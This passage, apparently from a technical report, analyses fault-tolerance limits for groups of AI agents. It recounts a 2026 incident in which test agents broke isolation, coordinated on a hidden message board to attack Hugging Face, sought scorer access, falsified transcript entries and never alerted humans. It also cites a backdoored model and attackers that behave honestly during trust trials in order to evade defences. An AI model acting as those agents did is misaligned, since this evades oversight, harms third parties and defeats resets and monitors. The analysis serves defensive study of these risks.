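| Three programs by coding agents (Ron and colleagues) | One program | 66% fewer failures |
| Three models of similar accuracy (Chen) | Three answers from the best model | Accuracy 2.7 percentage points higher |
| Any three of 15 models, hard questions (Chen) | The best of the three | Accuracy 10 percentage points lower |
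| Five models of similar accuracy (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Teams of each model alone | 6.6% less error |
| The same five models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | A team of the best of the five | No reliable difference |

The third row shows a loss because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. A mixture also has to beat the best model a designer could have used instead. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared 4,928 mixtures with a team of copies of their most accurate model, and none was significantly better. The gain in the second row is an average over many ways of dividing the data. On the mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more correlated, Chen found a gain of 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

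These figures all measure average performance, not how much a mixture lowers e, the number of honest agents that wrongly approve the same harmful change. A mixture with slightly lower average accuracy could still be safer if it had fewer large shared failures, but showing this would require measuring those failures directly.

The thresholds do show how a designer should distribute the agents if each model family can fail as a unit. Consider the group of thirteen with f = 2 again, and suppose the g honest agents in one family may all approve a harmful change or all reject a good one. Then e and u both equal g. Since quorums must overlap, q must be at least eight. A good change must still pass with the other 11 − g honest votes, so g can be at most three. The designer therefore needs at least five families, with no more than three agents from each.

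This calculation assumes that only one family fails at a time and that the other honest agents make no mistakes. The measurements give little reason to rely on these assumptions. On a mixture of easier questions, Chen found average error correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On harder questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on whether models wrongly approved the same bad cases. Buying models from several companies is therefore a weak remedy unless tests show that the models' errors differ.

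Ghanem lists what two AI systems may have in common even if their makers differ: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Models from different companies are often trained on much of the same public text. He proposes dividing the rate at which a checker misses a particular model's flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws from an independent source. If it misses 30% of the model's flaws and 10% of the independent ones, the ratio is 3, and the checker is a poor choice for that model. A ratio of 1 would indicate independence.

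Shared evidence can also cause agents to be wrong together. The protocol of He and Yu requires every validator to judge the same package of evidence, so that votes on different facts cannot count towards one decision. A false statement in the package therefore reaches every validator, regardless of which model each one runs, just as a faulty radar misleads every processor that depends on it.

### Checks that do not depend on a model's judgement

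A conventional program can sometimes provide the independent check that another model cannot. In the opening case, a program could reject any request that would let this account cross the forbidden boundary, so the harmful change would fail even if every validator approved it. Ghanem argues that conventional programs, and mathematical proofs about software, can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover.

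They cover only what somebody has specified. If the boundary is missing from the written policy, the program will allow the change, just as the validators did. An error in the specification passes every check against that specification. Ghanem therefore leaves it to people to decide what the specification should require. People can share blind spots too, and a reviewer who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its mistake.

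### From shared errors to shared goals

These studies measure errors of fact and reasoning, such as a wrong sum, a faulty program or a poor estimate. None directly tests whether models of one family come to pursue the same wrong goal. The distinction matters because an agent may approve a change it knows is harmful.

One test by Kim and colleagues comes closer to a question of values. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés matched job descriptions, which depends partly on how much weight one gives to different qualities. The models' ratings tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction, with a typical correlation of about 0.65. In a simulation, twenty employers each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest. About 20% of applicants received no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had chosen independently at random. This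 does not show that the models shared a harmful preference, because some applicants may have been unsuitable and human ratings are not a perfect standard.

The study also found that some judges assessed models from their own company especially leniently. This bias could matter when a validator assesses a proposal from a related agent. But it might come from shared factual errors, so it does not show that the judges were favoring related models on purpose.

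If training gives a model a harmful tendency, every exact copy starts with it. Ghanem cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model learned to insert exploitable bugs when a trigger appeared, and kept doing so after safety training. Copies of such a model could all respond to the same trigger without exchanging a message, whereas agents that convert one another need some form of contact. The experiment does not show how often related but separately trained models would develop the same tendency.

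A direct test could give several models from one family tasks that conflict with some other goal. It would measure how often each model deviates and how often many deviate at once, then compare these rates with those of other families. The same thresholds would apply. An agent that deliberately approves a harmful change but otherwise obeys the voting rules adds to e, and one that also equivocates adds to f.

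Estimating e would be harder than for ordinary mistakes, because an agent with a changed goal might recognise the test and vote correctly until it ends. The group of thirteen could then pass its tests with e = 4 but have e = 11 when in use, and no quorum would stop the harmful change.

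## When most agents deviate or the deviation spreads

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, coordinating through a channel OpenAI had not meant them to have. The rules in the earlier sections assume that deviant agents are a minority whose number never exceeds a fixed f. But most of the agents in this channel joined the attack, and the number taking part grew within hours.

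### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model undergoing cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. The most detailed account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining messages and transcripts.

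OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a hacking exercise. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises could not be solved in the intended way. Agents given those exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another in a software store they all used. On the evening of July 8, one agent posted a request for help there.

| Time | Agents involved |
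|---|---|
| Three hours after the first message | 53 had posted |
| Six hours after | 76 had posted |
| Early July 11, as the attack began to gather pace | about 20% of those on the board were taking part |
| Later on July 11 | over 90% were taking part |
| By July 13 | about 1,200 had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack |

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of them stopped running at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

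These figures are approximate. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and relied on AI agents to read most of them. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that its agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

### Comparing the numbers with the bound

Under n ≥ 3f + 1, a group of 1,200 agents can tolerate at most 399 Byzantine ones. With signed messages and a majority vote, it could tolerate 599. The 700 agents that joined the attack exceed both limits.

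The incident tests only the assumption that few agents are deviant. No consensus algorithm failed, because the agents were not running one. They had no quorum, no agreed list of members and no common decision to make.

The result of that test also depends on which agents one counts. The 1,200 were the agents that found the message board, out of tens of thousands. If OpenAI launched 20,000, for example, the attackers were 3.5% of the total, well within the bound. But agents that never found the board had no chance to join, so their absence from the attack is weak evidence that they would have refused. All 1,200 were also deviant in a milder sense, because they were supposed to work in isolation.

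A vote among the agents on the board would probably not have stopped the attack. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. A group of that size can tolerate up to 177 Byzantine agents and needs a quorum of 356. Over 90% of them, or at least 480, joined in. If they had voted as they acted, the attack would have been approved by more than 120 votes above the quorum.

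### A shared aim or a spreading one

Many agents can deviate together because one cause affects them all, as in the previous section, or because some of them influence the others. Cutting communication between agents helps only in the second case.

METR had its analysis agents list the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
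|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their exercise, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Access to shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These classifications, which METR did not check closely, suggest that nearly all the agents had a reason of their own and that they had the same reason. About 95% ran the same model, and the agents had similar exercises and shared a belief about how their work would be scored. Only a quarter were following an assignment.

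Communication still changed what the agents did. They learned from the board that an attack was possible, and some cited the others' behaviour as a reason to take part. One recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Others risked failing their own exercise to gain information for the group. Most likely, a common motive made the agents receptive, and the board gave them an opportunity, a plan and other agents to act with. The evidence doesn't show how much each influence mattered, because nobody ran the same agents without the board.

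Honest objections had some effect. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it. But the veto was an informal custom, and silence counted as consent. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead. A quorum protocol treats silence as a missing vote, so a proposal fails if nobody answers.

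No agent alerted a human. METR's search of the transcripts found at most six that even considered it.

### When f changes from round to round

If deviant agents can convert honest ones, f can't be treated as a constant. Suppose one agent out of 1,200 is deviant and every deviant converts one honest agent per step. After eight steps there are 256 deviants, which is within the limit of 399. After nine there are 512, and the protocol's guarantees no longer hold.

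The share of deviants rose from 20% to 90%, which is little more than two doublings, though it did not double at a steady rate and the attack did not start from a single agent. The share passed the limit of one third before it had doubled once, so an operator who measured it at 20% would have had very little time to respond.

*Reaching (and Maintaining) Agreement in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (Garay, 1994) studies faults that move between agents, which distributed-systems theory calls mobile Byzantine faults. In this model, an adversary controls at most f agents in any round, but it can release some and take over others between rounds, so over time it may have controlled every agent. A released agent, called cured, runs the correct program again, but its memory may still contain whatever the adversary left there.

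Cured agents raise the number of agents a group needs, and by how much depends on what they do in their first round of freedom. A general rule for mixed faults gives the bounds. If a agents may equivocate, s may send the same false value to everyone, and b fail in a way that everyone notices, then agreement requires

n > 3a + 2s + b.

In a mobile model, the f agents the adversary controls always count towards a. There may be another f cured agents, which count according to their behaviour.

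| What cured agents do | Faults | Requirement | Largest f for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know they were faulty and stay silent for a round | a = f, b = f | n > 4f | 299 |
| Do not know, and send everyone the same corrupted value | a = f, s = f | n > 5f | 239 |
| Do not know, and may send different corrupted values | a = 2f, s = 0, b = 0 | n > 6f | 199 |

Bonomi and colleagues (2016) made this connection in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults* and showed that the trimming rules W-MSR descends from still work when these larger groups are available.

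In the model, the adversary can control at most f agents at a time, so once it reaches that limit, it must release one agent to take over another. Persuasion has no such limit, because an agent that converts another remains deviant itself. To keep the number of deviant agents from exceeding f, something outside the adversary's control has to cure agents at least as fast as others are converted.

Castro and Liskov's work on proactive recovery does this for ordinary servers by restarting each one regularly from a clean copy of its program. Any number of servers may then fail over the life of the system, as long as fewer than a third do so within one short period. The same approach gives a rough estimate of how often AI agents would need to be reset. Suppose each deviant converts k agents per hour while nearly everyone else is honest, and the operator resets each agent at random, on average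 once every T hours. The deviant share i then changes at the rate

di/dt = k i(1 − i) − i/T.

If kT is below 1, the deviation dies out. Otherwise the share of deviant agents settles at 1 − 1/(kT), which is below one third only if kT is less than 1.5. For example, if a deviant converts another agent every two hours (k = 0.5 per hour), the time between resets, T, must be under three hours to keep the share below one third, and under two hours for the deviation to die out.

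This calculation assumes that a reset agent is honest again. The July incident gives two reasons to doubt that. On July 6, before the attack, OpenAI had moved to a fresh copy of the software store, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted its experiments on July 7, and by the afternoon of July 8 agents had set up a new board. A few hours later, an agent unaware of that board set up another, which became the one they mainly used. The agents had no memory of the previous episode, but they had the same training and faced the same kind of impossible exercise.

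A reset can also fail because agents store memory outside themselves. Some agents' working environments occasionally crashed and returned to an earlier state, and METR found that agents began to back up their notes on the message board, where a reset agent could read them and carry on. An effective reset must also clear whatever the agents share, and replace the model or the task if either caused the deviation.

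### Networks that spread agreement and deviation

An operator can also try to contain deviation by limiting which agents communicate, but agreement depends on the same links that spread deviation. Zhang and colleagues studied contagion alongside consensus. In their model, an agent becomes infected once at least r of its neighbours are infected, and it never recovers. A group is r-reachable if at least one member has r or more neighbours outside the group. In a network of n agents, an infection will reach every agent, whichever m agents it starts with, if and only if every group of up to n − m agents is r-reachable.

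The condition works because an infection can stop only if the remaining healthy agents form a group it cannot enter. If that group is r-reachable, at least one member must become infected, because everyone outside the group already is. The process then repeats with the smaller group until every agent is infected.

In the ten-agent network, the sparse links that kept the A and B groups from agreeing under W-MSR also keep deviation from spreading between them. If it takes two deviant neighbours to convert an agent, the B agents stay honest even when all five A agents are deviant, because each B agent has only one deviant neighbour. Adding agent Z, which is linked to all ten, makes the network 2-robust but also lets the deviation spread. The A agents convert Z, which gives every B agent a second deviant neighbour, so the B agents become deviant too.

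In a fully connected group of thirteen agents, W-MSR can tolerate three Byzantine agents that send false numbers. But if three deviant neighbours are enough to convert an agent, those three can convert the other ten in one step.

In random networks too, the density of links that makes a network robust also lets deviation spread. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in very large networks where links form independently, every group except those containing almost everyone is r-reachable once links are slightly more frequent than r-robustness requires. Any 5% of the agents, or any other fixed share, can then infect all the others. A random network robust enough for W-MSR therefore also spreads any deviation that needs no more than 2f + 1 deviant neighbours to convert an agent.

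Real agents are unlikely to have one fixed threshold, and some may recover. The model still shows that separating agents into groups works well when deviation starts in one place but badly when it starts in many. Suppose an operator divides 1,200 agents into 40 groups of 30, with no links between groups, and each group casts one vote. A system with 40 votes can tolerate 13 Byzantine ones, so it survives even if all 390 agents in 13 groups become deviant. But 14 deviants in different groups could defeat it if each converted its own group.

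The isolation between groups also has to work in practice. OpenAI had intended to isolate its agents completely, but a shared software store connected them. Separate groups that run the same model on the same tasks may also deviate without any contact, as the two independently created message boards suggest.

### Stubborn neighbours

Experiments with language models give some idea of how easily one agent can convert others. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, described such groups with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to explain how people change their opinions in discussion. Each agent's next belief is a mixture of three things:

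b_i(t + 1) = γ_i s_i + (1 − γ_i) α_i b_i(t) + (1 − γ_i)(1 − α_i) Σ w_ij b_j(t).

Here s_i is the belief agent i started with, b_i(t) is its current belief, and the sum is the average belief of its neighbours, weighted by how much attention the agent gives each one. γ_i measures how firmly the agent holds to its starting belief, and α_i measures how slowly it changes its current one. Both lie between 0 and 1.

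With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, for example, an agent gives 20% of the weight to its starting belief, 40% to its current belief and 40% to its neighbours. Suppose it starts out 90% confident in a correct answer, and its only neighbour is an attacker that always reports 0% confidence in that answer. The agent's confidence falls to 54% after one round and 40% after two, and settles at 30%. If γ were 0, its confidence would fall to zero, as under plain averaging.

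Attachment to a starting belief limits how far the attacker can move the group, but the attacker's position in the network still matters. Abedini and colleagues derived how much weight the attacker's belief has in the group's final average. The table gives this weight for γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 when agents pay equal attention to all their neighbours. The last column shows how often honest agents gave up a correct answer in their experiments with groups of six.

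| Attacker's position | Weight, 6 agents | Weight, 100 agents | Correct answers lost, 6 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of a star | 72% | 67% | 65% |
| Fully connected group | 40% | 3% | 33% |
| Edge of a star | 29% | 2% | 24% |

Adding honest agents reduces an attacker's influence in a fully connected group but has little effect on an attacker at the centre of a star, because the outer agents hear only from the attacker. Group size also offers less protection if the attacker holds the other agents' attention. If each agent in a very large, fully connected group gave the attacker 20% of its attention, the attacker's weight would be 29% instead of close to zero.

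In the experiments, six language models answered 200 multiple-choice questions about common sense and the choice of software tools. The attacker received a random wrong answer and instructions to defend it for ten rounds. Abedini and colleagues counted only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly without an attacker present.

The result for an attacker at the edge of a star network is evidence that honest agents spread the error. Such an attacker communicates only with the centre, which is one of five honest agents. Converting the centre every time would account for a loss of only 20%. The average loss was 24%, so unless agents changed their answers by chance, the converted centre must have passed the error on.

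The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' stated beliefs, depending on the model. It also predicted the last three rounds from the earlier ones with somewhat lower accuracy, but beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, so a forecast of no change might also have done well. Another reason for caution is Dhayalkar's finding that many answers fall outside the range of opinions an agent has seen, which the formula cannot produce.

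Abedini and colleagues found that making honest agents more stubborn generally reduced the damage. But stubborn agents also find it harder to agree, and an honest agent that is stubborn and wrong gains influence. They therefore proposed a defence based on trust. The operator tests the agents on questions with known answers and tells each agent how reliable its neighbours have been. An agent that gets 80% right, for instance, receives a trust score of 0.8² = 0.64.

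They tested scores fixed after ten trial questions and scores that the operator also updated on a random fifth of later questions. They then let the attacker answer honestly during the trial.

| Model | No defence | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker honest in trial | Updated scores, attacker honest in trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
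| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

The fixed scores worked against an attacker that was always dishonest, but they made a patient attacker far more dangerous than with no defence. Updating the scores helped, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence. The attacker had an advantage here because it knew when the trial took place. An agent that deviates only on questions whose answers the operator doesn't know could remain trusted indefinitely.

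These conversions lasted for one question and took at most ten rounds. Much less is known about deviation that builds up over weeks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and the time a threat takes to appear. Slow threats involving several agents or their wider environment made up 6.3% of the classifications, and none of the benchmarks in the survey tested for slow threats. One person did the sorting, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

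### Committed minorities

A group that has settled on a convention is harder to change, but a minority that never gives way can still overturn the convention. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), pairs of language-model agents repeatedly chose a name from a list, and each agent was rewarded if the two names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet the whole population came to use one name. The researchers then added agents that always chose the same alternative name. Once there were enough of them, the others switched to that name. The number required varied with the model and the convention.

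The majority-force formula of De Marzo and colleagues shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose nearly everyone in a large group uses label A, and a share c of the agents always reports B. If the others follow the formula, the lead of A over B, called m, settles where

m = (1 − c) tanh(βm) − c.

When c is small, this equation has a solution with A well ahead. As c grows, A's lead shrinks, and at a threshold the solution disappears and the group moves to B. The threshold is about 16% for β = 2 and about 28% for β = 3.75.

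Both figures are below the third that the classical bound allows, so a group of 100 such agents could lose its convention to a minority that a proper protocol would tolerate. Because the agents tend to follow the majority, a group is most vulnerable before it has agreed, when a few Byzantine agents can sway an even split. Once nearly everyone has adopted a convention, the same tendency protects it.

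### Identities that cost nothing

An attacker who can't convert honest agents may be able to outnumber them. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines networks in which one participant can pose as many. A bound on f, the number of faulty members, offers no protection if a single attacker can register as many times as it likes.

Participants can try to expose false identities by giving everyone a task that uses up computing power. Douceur showed that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can still pass as ten members. If the tests are not simultaneous, the attacker can pass as any number by reusing the same machine for one identity after another. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails once the attacker has enough identities to vouch for new false ones. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks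 are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

Signatures alone do not help, since each copy of an agent can generate its own key. On the message board, anyone could post under any name, and some agents began to sign their messages after one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of July 13, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but not that each name belonged to a different agent.

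Controlling f therefore has to begin with controlling admission. An operator can issue a fixed number of identities, refuse copies that agents create themselves, and give each owner one vote. If four companies each have one vote, the group tolerates one dishonest company, however many agents that company runs. This requires someone all the members trust to keep the register.

Admission limits would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI had launched all the agents itself. Such limits stop an outsider from adding deviant agents but don't stop existing members from becoming deviant later. A smaller batch would have contained fewer potential attackers, but the bound depends on their share of the group, which might have been the same.

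OpenAI's planned changes rely mostly on controls outside the group. Its technical report lists tighter network access, stronger confinement of the agents, monitoring of their reasoning, further alignment training and faster incident response. OpenAI also claims that its product safeguards would have recognised the attack as unsafe. None of these measures needs an honest majority, but each has to work when the agents are trying to get around it. A monitor, for example, needs records that the agents cannot change. About 7% of the transcripts METR reviewed contained entries the agents had falsified, although the cases it found were all small tests.

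Someone also has to act on what the monitor finds. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed and failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.
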